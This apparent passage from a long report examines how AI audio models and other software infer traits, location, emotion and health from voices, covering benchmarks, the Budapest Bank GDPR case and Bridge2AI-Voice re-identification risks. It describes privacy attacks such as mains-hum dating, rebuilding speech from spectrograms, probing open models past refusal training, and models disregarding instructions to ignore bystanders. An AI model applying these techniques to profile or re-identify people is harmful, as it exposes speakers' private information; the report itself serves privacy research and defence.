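5. The text model combines the guesses from all of a person's clips.

Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100 on the imaginary people. Gemini alone scored 76.9, and Claude alone, working from transcripts and descriptions, scored 69.6. A near miss on income or age earned partial credit, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers.

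Most of the information about income came from words and described sounds, since Claude scored 83.5 without audio, close to the 87.5 Gifts scored. This helps explain the weak income results in HearSay, where the models had little information besides the voice. For health, most of the information came from the audio itself, with Claude scoring 45.4 and Gifts 97.8.

The main weakness is that the experts picked clips because they suggested a trait. Screenwriters and actors also want viewers to grasp who a character is, so the clips contain clues that an ordinary recording may lack. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were wrong about income or social class, they guessed too high more than 90% of the time.

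Fifty people also profiled three of the imaginary speakers and were allowed to use search engines and chatbots. They scored 67.3 on average and took 34.7 minutes, while Gifts scored 89.8 in 8.2 minutes. People came fairly close on age, income and social class but did much worse on accent, habits and personality. Three profiles are too few to show that the software is better than people, but its speed matters more for privacy. At under three minutes per person, with no human listening, an attacker could profile everyone in a large set of stolen recordings.

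Two defences reduced the scores. Giving the models examples with false traits lowered Gifts's score from 86.7 to 58.3, but only the company running the model would probably do this, since an attacker would leave the examples out. Adding noise made of speech sounds lowered it to 46.2. The noise also makes the speech hard for people to understand, so it suits someone worried about a hidden microphone but is useless for talking to an assistant.

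### Mains hum can date a recording

Location was not among the 12 traits, but recordings contain several clues to it. One is the hum of electrical equipment, which a nearby microphone can pick up. The equipment hums at the same rate as the mains current, which alternates 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times in the United States and Canada.

The rate drifts slightly as demand for power changes, and it drifts in nearly the same way across a whole interconnected grid. This makes the hum usable as a timestamp:

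1. Software filters the recording to a narrow band around 50 or 60 hertz.
2. It measures the exact rate from moment to moment, for example 49.98, then 49.99, then 50.02.
3. It slides this sequence along a log of the grid's past frequency until the two match.

Matching the mains hum in a recording to a power grid's frequency log gives the time of recording, even if someone has deleted the date from the file. Comparing the hum with logs from several grids can also show which grid the equipment was on.

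A classifier can identify a recording's power grid without a frequency log from the same moment, because frequency fluctuates differently on different grids. In *InterGridNet*, Korgialas, Tsingalis and colleagues (2025) trained one on nine grids. The 100 test samples included some from other grids, which it had to label as unknown, and it classified 92% of the samples correctly. The conditions were favourable because each sample lasted ten minutes, 60 came straight from the mains through a special circuit, and the other 40 came from microphones placed near large electrical devices. In an earlier check on 50 samples, accuracy was 97% for the mains recordings and 80% for the microphone recordings.

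Many recordings contain no usable mains hum. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) reports that a better way of measuring the frequency raised the share of recordings with a usable trace from 10% to 38%. It also warns that AI-generated video can contain a line at the mains frequency, so only a match with a grid's log is strong evidence. A ten-second request to a phone assistant is probably too short for a reliable match. A long call or podcast recorded beside a desk lamp is more likely to allow one, but the hum would identify only the grid, which may serve several countries.

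### Narrowing down the place

Background sounds and speech can reveal a speaker's location much more precisely. *The Sonar Moment* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 audio language models on 1,444 clips from 72 countries and territories. The clips come from Aporee, a website where volunteers place sound recordings on a world map, so their true coordinates are known.

| Model | Median error | Mean error | Right country | Within 10 km |
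|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 480 km | 2,181 km | 51% | 19% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 1,716 km | 4,068 km | 37% | 10% |
| Mimo-Audio, the best open model | 3,450 km | 4,853 km | 20% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 10,062 km | 9,869 km | 1% | 0% |

The mean error is much larger than the median because some guesses were on the wrong continent and because the team scored every refusal as an error of 10,000 km. A quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's guesses were within 55 km of the true location, and 7% were within 1 km.

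Speech helped the models most in locating a recording. Gemini 3 Pro's mean error was 1,548 km on clips with speech and 3,727 km on clips without. One clip included speech about travel towards Uppsala via Arlanda and Knivsta, and three of the tested models correctly chose Stockholm. Gemini named Essaouira in Morocco for another clip, based on a call to prayer, gulls, coastal wind, French speech and motorcycles in narrow streets. Most of the other models focused on the call to prayer and guessed cities such as Istanbul or Mumbai. A third clip had no speech, but Gemini still placed it in Berlin, partly from a blackbird's call.

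These results overstate what a model can do with an ordinary recording, because Zhang and colleagues kept only clips that seemed possible to locate. They scored each clip by

localisability = Σ aᵢtᵢ − Σ bⱼtⱼ

where t is the share of the clip in which a sound is present, a is the weight of a helpful sound and b is the weight of an unhelpful one. Suppose speech has a weight of 2 and fills 80% of a clip, and rain has a weight of 0.5 and fills half of it. The score is 1.6 − 0.25 = 1.35, which passes the team's threshold of 1. The weights came from the reasoning of an earlier Gemini model, which may favour that family of models. The team then picked the final clips by hand, and Europe, Asia and North America are heavily overrepresented.

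Language and accent can also mislead, because they show where a person learned to speak, not where she is now. When Gemini 3 Pro named the wrong country, the most common cause was a language spoken in several places. An attacker can often correct such errors with other details. For instance, dozens of towns may share a street name mentioned in the speech, but a bus announcement in the background may narrow the options to one.

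### Bystanders in the recording

The same models can extract information about people who never meant to use them. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can follow an instruction to ignore everyone but the main speaker. The test uses 200 of the 3,968 recordings in the team's collection. For half of these, pairs of volunteers acted out scenes from places such as a coffee shop, a gym or a waiting room, and the bystander's script often contained health details or travel plans. The team made the other half from meeting recordings, with the second voice ten decibels quieter.

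Each test recording has five questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander, and each question has five options, including "I don't know". At first, the models were allowed to answer questions about both people. Then the prompt described the main speaker and told the models to listen only to that person, which made "I don't know" the right answer to every question about the bystander.

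| System | Correct about the bystander when allowed to answer | "I don't know" when told to ignore the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 43.2% | 44.5% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 67.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 48.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B after extra training | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 54.7% | 31.5% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini after extra training | 81.0% | 96.1% |

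Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked an answer about the bystander in about 41% of cases, despite the instruction. Extra training on about 75,000 questions nearly solved the problem for the two models that received it. Half of the test used recordings made by the same process as the training recordings, so the models may do worse in a real café. The instruction also described what the main speaker was talking about, which a smart speaker in a kitchen wouldn't know in advance.

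### Refusals in voice products

Companies that sell voice assistants mostly rely on refusals to prevent this kind of profiling. The fullest published figures, now more than two years old, are in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, with an exception for famous quotations. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. Correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%.

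OpenAI divided questions about other traits into two kinds. The model should refuse requests for "ungrounded inference", which covers traits that OpenAI believes no one can determine from audio alone, such as race, intelligence, occupation or socio-economic status. For "sensitive trait attribution", which covers traits a listener could plausibly hear, such as accent or nationality, the model should give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British. The released version followed these rules in 84% of tests, compared with 60% for the early version.

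The first rule protects people mainly from bad guesses. If social class can't be detected from a voice, a refusal withholds no true information, but it may spare someone a false and harmful label. HearSay's results mostly support OpenAI's view of class and income. The second rule lets the model reveal a speaker's accent, which is one of the traits that models can detect.

Outside tests found gaps in OpenAI's safeguards. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could infer a speaker's identity, gender and emotional state in experiments, although OpenAI's policies prohibit it. In HearSay, GPT-4o-Audio refused 94% of questions about income but only 49% of those about social class. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in OpenAI's system card, because HearSay's prompts went directly to the model and the card concentrates on ChatGPT.

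Low accuracy also doesn't show that a model can't detect a trait. GPT-4o-Audio answered 37% of HearSay's questions about sex and got only about one in nine of those right, far below chance. Most of these answers were probably evasions that the judge did not count as refusals.

OpenAI has since replaced the model and published less on this point. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model with stronger reasoning for developers. Two months later, OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini the default voice models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried to get the models to identify speakers and sensitive traits, and that later rounds of testing confirmed the safeguards were robust. Its account of this testing gives no refusal rates for speaker identification or sensitive traits. HearSay doesn't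 cover any of these models.

### Refusing an answer and being unable to infer it

Refusal training changes a model's answers much more than its abilities. The clearest evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-Omni extra training. The model learned to decline 94% of questions about bystanders when told to ignore them. When allowed to answer, however, it got 82% of the same questions right, up from 48% before the training. Only the wording of the instruction kept the model from revealing what it could infer about bystanders, so whoever writes the instruction controls whether it does.

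Someone who can run an open model on their own computer can infer a speaker's traits without asking the model questions. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the model's internal numbers. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses probes to test for speaker identity and gender in four networks built to represent sounds in general. An attacker can also choose a model that refuses less often. The nine open models in HearSay refused fewer than 1% of questions about a speaker's sex.

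Refusals are still useful in a consumer product because they stop most people who are curious about a stranger's voice, few of whom will train a probe. They don't prevent a company from analysing its own recordings.

*The Model Hears You* proposes limiting what the model receives. This follows the principle of least privilege, a rule in computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. A text model that needs only the words could receive a transcript from a speech recogniser instead of the audio.

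A transcript still contains whatever people said, and Claude scored 69.6 on the profiles in *The Man Behind the Sound* from text alone. Zhan and colleagues also tested a system in which software separated out the main voice, a speech recogniser transcribed it, and GPT-4o read the transcript. The separation was imperfect, and GPT-4o could still answer 51% of the questions about the bystander.

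## Budapest Bank's analysis of emotion in customer calls

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls and used software to guess which callers were angry, without telling them. On 8 February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH) fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. According to *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), a guide by the law firm CMS, this is still the country's largest GDPR fine.

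The authority learned of the analysis during another procedure and opened its own investigation in 2021. Its findings appear in NAIH's *Annual Report 2021* and in a summary that the board of European data protection authorities republished, EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Each night the software worked through the new recordings:

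1. It searched each call for keywords from a fixed list.
2. It measured silences, overlapping talk, and the speed, volume and tone of the voices.
3. It guessed the caller's emotional state.
4. It ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry.

Senior employees then used the list to choose whom to call back. The software kept the keywords and emotions with each recording for 45 days, and staff could replay the calls during that time. The bank also used the results to assess its customer service staff.

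The measurements in the second step come from another law firm's account, Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). Lewis Silkin adds that the bank denied storing identifiable data, but the authority disagreed because each call had a unique number that could be used to identify the customer.

The privacy notice for callers mentioned quality control and preventing complaints. It contained nothing of substance about voice analysis, and it left out two of the bank's aims, keeping customers from leaving and making staff more efficient. The bank said that telling callers would make the introduction to each call too long. Callers also had no way to object.

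### Why the bank's legal basis failed

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests. Budapest Bank relied on legitimate interests, citing its interest in retaining customers and working more efficiently. This ground doesn't require consent, but the organisation must name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and apply a balancing test to check that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. People can also object to this use of their data.

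The authority found that the bank's written balancing test showed only that the analysis served the bank, and did not consider proportionality or the customers' interests. The bank's impact assessment had rated the processing as high-risk but offered no real remedies. In both documents, the bank treated customers' rights as secure, although it had known for years that it neither properly informed customers nor gave them a way to object. The authority concluded that no ground in Article 6 applied, and that only informed, freely given consent could have supported the analysis.

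The quality of the software also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the authority found it poor at predicting emotions, which makes such an intrusive tool hard to defend as necessary. It also reports that the authority considered emotion analysis acceptable only in rare situations, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The bank could continue the rest of the voice analysis only if it informed callers properly and let them object. It also had to limit its analysis of employees to what was necessary and tell them about the consequences. Liber and Bereczki (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, report that a court later upheld the decision.

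Accounts of the case differ on Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority found automated decision-making because the ranking influenced the staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), the authority concluded that the software made no direct decision, and so did not assess Article 22. The published list of breaches supports the Forum's account because it omits Article 22. Having an employee choose from the ranking may therefore have kept the bank from breaching Article 22, but it made no difference to the fine.

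### How software guesses an emotion

Speech emotion recognition uses properties of the voice that tend to change with mood, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal cords. Anger often makes speech louder and higher, while sadness often makes it quieter and slower. Joy can also make speech louder and higher, so the sound is a better guide to how agitated people are than to whether they are pleased. Older systems summarise measurements of these properties over an utterance and train a classifier on the summary. Newer ones, like the best speaker verification systems, adapt a network already trained on unlabelled speech, but they do so using examples labelled with emotions.

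The labels are the harder problem, because developers can't observe an emotion directly. In acted speech, the label is usually the emotion the actor was asked to portray. In spontaneous speech, listeners usually vote on it. If two of five listeners choose "angry", one "neutral", one "sad" and one "disgusted", the label becomes "angry", although the other three chose something else. A model trained on such votes learns to predict what listeners would think the speaker felt.

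Acted corpora also tend to leave out unclear cases, whereas a bank has to deal with callers whose emotions are ambiguous. Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues (2005), in *A Database of German Emotional Speech*, recorded ten actors saying ten sentences in seven emotional states, including neutral. They kept only the clips that more than 60% of listeners found natural and whose emotion more than 80% recognised.

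Models recognize emotion much less accurately in spontaneous speech than in acted speech. In 2021, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues tested a model on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of 24 actors speaking two sentences in eight emotional styles. Using sound alone, the model identified the intended style in about 82% of clips from actors it had not heard in training. Human listeners given only the sound had identified about 60%, so the model had probably learned the actors' habits as well as signs of emotion. In a 2024 challenge on spontaneous speech from podcasts, the winning system, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, matched the label chosen by listeners about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight emotions. The two lists of emotions differ slightly, but that explains little of the gap.

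### Does a voice reveal what someone feels?

Some psychologists doubt that better data would solve the problem. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, and expressions vary with culture and situation. The same objection applies to voices. Some angry customers become quiet and polite, and customers who aren't angry may raise their voices because the line is bad or they are hard of hearing.

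Researchers who find vocal cues useful reply that the cues can be informative on average without being reliable in each case. Laukka, Neiberg and colleagues (2011), in *Expression of affect in spontaneous speech*, tested this on recordings similar to the bank's, from voice-controlled telephone services. Using 200 utterances from 64 callers, they compared each caller's irritated or resigned speech with the same person's neutral speech. The acoustic differences resembled those in acted speech but were smaller. Software separated irritation, resignation and neutral speech about as well as people did. However, the standard was again the listeners' judgement, and clear examples of irritation were rare.

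Because few callers are angry, a ranked list can consist mostly of people who are not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers are angry, and the software flags 80% of the angry callers and 10% of the others. It flags 40 angry callers and 95 who are not angry, so about 30% of the 135 people on the list are angry. The list is still useful to the bank, because only 5% of callers chosen at random would be angry, but about 70% of the people on it are wrongly labelled angry. The two camps are partly answering different questions, and data protection law is mostly concerned with the individual caller.

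A wrong guess about a caller's emotions can harm the caller even though it reveals nothing true. Here the harm may have been only an unwanted phone call and a false note on a recording. But the same guess could influence how a bank treats a complaint or a late payment, and a customer who doesn't know about it can't correct it. The risk was greater for employees, because the bank used the software to assess their work. Averaging over hundreds of calls reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as repeatedly misreading an employee whose voice is naturally flat.

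More accurate software would make fewer of these errors, so the bank could justify its purpose more easily. It would also intrude more on callers, because it would expose feelings they had chosen to hide.

### When a voice gets extra protection

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. The sensitive categories include health data, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, but emotion is not a category of its own.

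Budapest Bank already knew who its customers were and analysed their voices for a purpose other than identifying them. The authority's list of breaches doesn't include Article 9, so an anger score computed from a call may not get the extra protection that Article 9 gives a voice login on the same call.

It is less clear whether the calls count as health data. A caller may mention an operation to explain a missed payment, and software that labels a voice "depressed" comes close to making a diagnosis. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection for sensitive data can extend to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive trait. This gives some support to Nautsch and colleagues' view that speech in general is likely to qualify. However, a court might distinguish between what software could infer from a recording and what a company actually tries to infer.

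### The AI Act bans part of the bank's system

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Much like the psychologists, the lawmakers objected that such systems have limited reliability, rely on signals that are not specific to one emotion, and generalise poorly.

The ban would apply to only part of what Budapest Bank did. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The Act instead classes emotion recognition on customers as high-risk, and anyone using it must inform the people exposed to it. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in amendments that received final approval in June 2026 (Cuatrecasas,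 *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The GDPR already applies, and the bank was found to have breached it in its treatment of both customers and staff.

The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions inferred from biometric data, which under the Act need not identify anyone. It therefore covers an anger score derived from a voice. The Commission's guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text, so a company could transcribe its calls and analyse the words instead. Software that detects a raised voice without inferring an emotion is also outside the definition. A supplier might therefore report only volume and interruptions and leave the supervisor to infer the emotion.

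### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The rules Budapest Bank broke included Article 6(4), which restricts reusing data for a purpose other than the original one. A company that wants to train a speech model on old service calls faces the same rule. It also needs a legal basis, regardless of whether the trained model is itself personal data, which is disputed.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make this easier in a package called the Digital Omnibus. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that one new article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI systems, and another would allow some sensitive data in training sets. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the member states opposed the first article in a draft of April 2026. But on 21 October the Council of the EU's *Digital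 rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position that includes a version of that article.

The position is not law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that.

Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, developers could use personal data without consent, but the balancing test and the right to object would remain. Training data could contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. A developer who found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A caller's remark about surgery might count as incidental, but a collection of recordings made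 to detect illness would not.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June commentary, recommended adopting both of the Commission's AI provisions. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, criticizes "massive loopholes for AI" in the Council's version. Much depends on whether the right to object works in practice. In the Budapest Bank case, the authority pointed out that this right loses its substance if people learn of the processing only after it is over. This is a serious problem for speech corpora because few people know their voices are in one, and an objection made after training is too late to keep the recording out of the model.

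The Council would also add a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. This rule suits a spreadsheet better than a speech corpus, because a recipient may be able to identify speakers by matching their recordings to a collection of named voices, such as VoxCeleb.

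## Health information in voice and the Bridge2AI-Voice corpus

A doctor can often confirm or rule out an illness without hearing the patient's voice, whereas the only way to check a guess that a caller is angry is to ask other listeners. Researchers can therefore measure how well software detects illness from speech if they have recordings linked to medical records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds Bridge2AI-Voice, a corpus meant to supply such recordings.

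### How illness changes a voice

Speaking requires close coordination of the lungs, vocal folds, tongue and lips. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which leaves a person's movements slow, small and stiff. The vocal folds may then close incompletely, which makes the voice soft and breathy, and pitch may vary less, so speech sounds monotonous. Some voices tremble, and pauses may fall in odd places. Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridge2AI-Voice*, which describes the corpus, that such changes can be the first symptom.

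Depression affects speech less directly. It can slow movement and thought, so depressed people tend to speak more slowly and quietly, pause longer and use a lower, flatter pitch. Tiredness or a sedative can do the same. Anxiety, which often accompanies depression, tends to raise pitch. Bensoussan and colleagues warn that much research on psychiatric conditions relies on small samples and may confuse the effects of illness with those of other causes.

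### In Parkinson's research, age explains much of the accuracy

In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on Bridge2AI-Voice spectrograms from 253 people, 106 of them with Parkinson's. The network flagged 68% of the people with Parkinson's (its sensitivity) and cleared 78% of those without it (its specificity).

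The patients averaged 72 years old and the healthy volunteers 45. Because voices change with age, the team compared the network with a simple formula that used only each person's age. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| People tested | Network | Age alone |
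|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Aged 60 to 80, US only | 0.726 | Not reported |

The last row matters because all 62 Canadians in the sample had Parkinson's, so any peculiarity of the Canadian recordings, such as the equipment, could have helped the network pick out patients. Shukla and colleagues consider 0.726 their least confounded estimate. None of the 13 earlier studies they reviewed had checked how well age alone would do.

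Shukla and colleagues had no separate group of patients recorded elsewhere, so the nearest substitute was an older release of the corpus, which contains largely the same people but spectrograms made with different settings. The AUC fell to 0.618. They attribute the drop to the settings, but the comparison group also changed, from healthy volunteers to 381 people without Parkinson's, many of whom probably had other conditions that affect the voice. This comparison is harder, but closer to what a clinic would face.

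Speech still carries detectable signs of Parkinson's disease. In *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025) found that a system built on Whisper matched or beat clinicians who had only the recordings, especially for younger patients, women and mild cases. It is uncertain how well such systems detect the disease in its early stages. In *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out that published results are hard to compare because studies use different recordings, languages and tests.

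### Depression studies report a wide range

*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 studies with samples of 14 to 9,337 people. Many studies had tried several models, so it pooled the best and worst results separately. The best averaged 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and the worst averaged 63% and 60%. The best results are probably too optimistic, because trying many models on a small sample can produce one that fits it by luck.

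Nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and most relied on symptom questionnaires instead of a clinical diagnosis. Maran and colleagues also found a lack of large studies testing whether the methods work across countries and settings, so there is no dependable figure for how well they work on people recorded elsewhere. Assuming 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is fairly generous for both diseases. These systems were also purpose-built, whereas the general audio models in HearSay did no better than chance on health.

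### A positive result is usually wrong

Suppose a company screens recordings of 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, which is roughly the prevalence of Parkinson's among people over 60, according to *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*. The test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
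| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |

Of the 2,060 people flagged, 80 have the disease, so a positive result is right about 4% of the time. Depression is more common, affecting about 3.8% of people worldwide, so a positive result from the same test would be right about 14% of the time. At 1% prevalence, specificity would have to rise to about 99.2% for a positive result to be right half the time.

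This problem can be hard to see in published studies because a large share of their participants are patients. In the Parkinson's study, 69% of the people the network flagged had the disease, but so did 42% of all participants.

An insurer could still profit on average from such a weak test by charging everyone it flags more. Flagged people are about 15 times as likely to have the disease as cleared people (3.9% against 0.25%), even though 96% of those flagged are healthy. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away 1,980 healthy applicants to avoid 80 with the disease. In practice, the employer would turn away even more healthy applicants for each one with the disease, since most job applicants are under 60 and Parkinson's is rarer among them.

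The harm to a wrongly flagged speaker depends on who runs the test. A clinic would follow up with an examination, which would probably clear her. An insurer might raise her premium without giving a reason. The 80 people correctly flagged have a different problem, because the company may learn of their illness before they do.

### How Bridge2AI-Voice collects and releases data

Bridge2AI-Voice recruits patients with voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders at specialist clinics, along with some healthy volunteers. Participants consent to being recorded and to having their data shared for research. They then hold vowels, read passages, describe pictures and do other tasks on a tablet. The corpus links the results to diagnoses, psychiatric questionnaires and personal details such as age, income, smoking and pregnancy.

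Consent has to be broad because the corpus serves studies that nobody has planned yet. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the worry that consent alone gives participants little privacy protection in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*.

The fourth major release of the Bridge2AI-Voice corpus covers 1,370 people and 189.7 hours of recordings from five sites in the United States and Canada. None of the PhysioNet releases below includes the audio. PhysioNet is a repository for medical research data.

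| Release | Participants | Recordings | Main change to the voice data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 306 | 12,523 | Spectrograms and other derived features |
| 2.0 | 442 | 19,271 | Spectrograms of free speech removed |
| 3.1 | 833 | 32,535 | Estimated tongue and lip movements, added in 3.0 |
| 4.0 | 1,370 | 48,226 | Word-by-word transcripts with timings |

Derived features are measurements that software computes from the sound. The project calls the ones it releases low-risk and withholds speaker embeddings as too identifying. US health privacy law helps explain this caution, because its simplest route to sharing medical data requires removing a list of identifiers that includes voiceprints. A hospital can instead ask an expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small, but that is harder to argue for raw audio.

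For recordings of spontaneous speech, the project releases only measurements such as pitch and loudness, because the speaker might have mentioned a name or a place. It also removes dates, replaces clinic names with codes and limits location to the country and the state or province.

Researchers can get the features by registering with PhysioNet as credentialed users and signing a data use agreement. To get the adult recordings, they must apply to an access committee and have their institution sign off, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026). Details of medication and drug use are also more tightly controlled. A separate collection covers 656 children aged 2 to 17, and PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) limits its use to non-commercial research.

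Clayton and colleagues question whether anyone can enforce data use agreements. Repositories often lack the means to monitor users, and a temporary ban is unlikely to deter misuse. The two main federal rules, on health privacy and research ethics, don't let people harmed by a breach sue. NIH data-sharing policies also treat commercial and academic researchers alike. Participants may not expect this, since people generally trust clinicians with their data more than they trust companies, employers or insurers.

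### Turning the features back into a voice

A spectrogram leaves out the phase, the position of each sound wave in its cycle, but software can estimate it well enough to rebuild the sound. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board published spectrogram images of cockpit sound from a fatal crash, although the law forbids it to release the recordings. A man with no background in audio used AI coding tools to turn the images into sound in about ten minutes, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

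The rebuilt speech can be used to identify the speaker. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) reports an experiment on 400 speech samples. Speech rebuilt from mel spectrograms, which space their frequency bands roughly as human hearing does, passed speaker verification against the original 90% of the time. Speech rebuilt from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a more compact summary of the spectrum, rarely passed.

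MFCCs usually protect the speaker by discarding fine detail, but those in Bridge2AI-Voice offer little of this protection. The project computes 60 coefficients from 60 frequency bands, so a user can largely reverse the calculation. The same release also contains ordinary and mel spectrograms.

The project tries to make speakers harder to identify by dropping every second time slice of the spectrogram. For audio sampled 16,000 times a second, the full spectrogram would have 100 slices of 201 numbers each second, or 20,100 numbers. Dropping half leaves 10,050, too few to recover the exact waveform. But each remaining slice covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 20 milliseconds, so together they still cover the whole recording. Speech synthesis software routinely generates convincing voices from about 8,000 numbers a second.

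An attacker may not need the audio, since speaker recognition networks usually work from spectrograms. The code for computing the features is public, so an attacker could convert VoxCeleb to the same format, train a recogniser on it and compute the speaker embeddings that the project withholds. No experiment described here tested this on Bridge2AI-Voice, so its success rate is unknown.

### Finding a participant by name

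The closest published test of clinical speech used raw audio. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who has a large collection of recordings from named speakers and uses it to try to identify speakers in an anonymous collection. They first simulated this with VoxCeleb, with five speakers appearing in both collections.

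| Comparisons | False matches per correct match | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 3 million | About 1 | About 50% |
| 6 million | 1.41 | 41% |

The system found about two of the five shared speakers on average. Matching all 1,370 Bridge2AI participants against VoxCeleb's 7,363 speakers would take about 10 million comparisons and, at the false-match rate in this test, produce about four false matches. Correct matches would be possible only if some participants were also in VoxCeleb. Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk appears small.

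The estimate could be too high or too low. The recogniser was trained on VoxCeleb itself, which probably made the test too easy, but it was also a 2020 design that newer systems have far surpassed.

The team also tested recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients. When the attacker's named samples were spoken sentences, matching them to a held "aaah" failed almost completely, with 98.5 false matches per correct one. When both recordings were held vowels, the ratio fell to 0.39. A vowel recording is therefore fairly safe from someone with a collection of interviews, but much less so from someone with vowel recordings from another clinic.

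A targeted search is more dangerous than a bulk one. *CANDOR* (2026), which describes a corpus of impaired speech, notes that knowing a person took part in a study can shrink the search to a single comparison. Suppose an employer knows that a colleague joined Bridge2AI-Voice, and that six participants, including her, have the same sex, age, state and diagnosis. If the employer compares a voicemail from her with all six at a false-match rate of 1%, the chance that any of the other five will match is only about 5%. The employer could then read her psychiatric questionnaires.

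Giving participants new codes doesn't prevent people from linking their records across releases. Shukla and colleagues used session codes to match 441 of the 442 people in version 2.0.1 to version 3.0.0, although the project had changed the participant numbers. Version 4.0 changed the session codes but kept the participant numbers and recording codes from 3.1. Researchers need such links to avoid counting one person twice, but the links also let someone with old files restore data the project later removed, such as the early free-speech spectrograms. Version 4.0 dropped 19 people, some because of changes to their consent or data-sharing status, and older copies may still contain their data.

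### What researchers lose

Researchers can do useful work with the features alone. The Parkinson's study used only spectrograms, and *Unifying Acoustic Features and Text with Multimodal LLMs for Neurodegenerative Screening* (2026) describes how a model can combine them with transcripts to estimate the stage of Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease.

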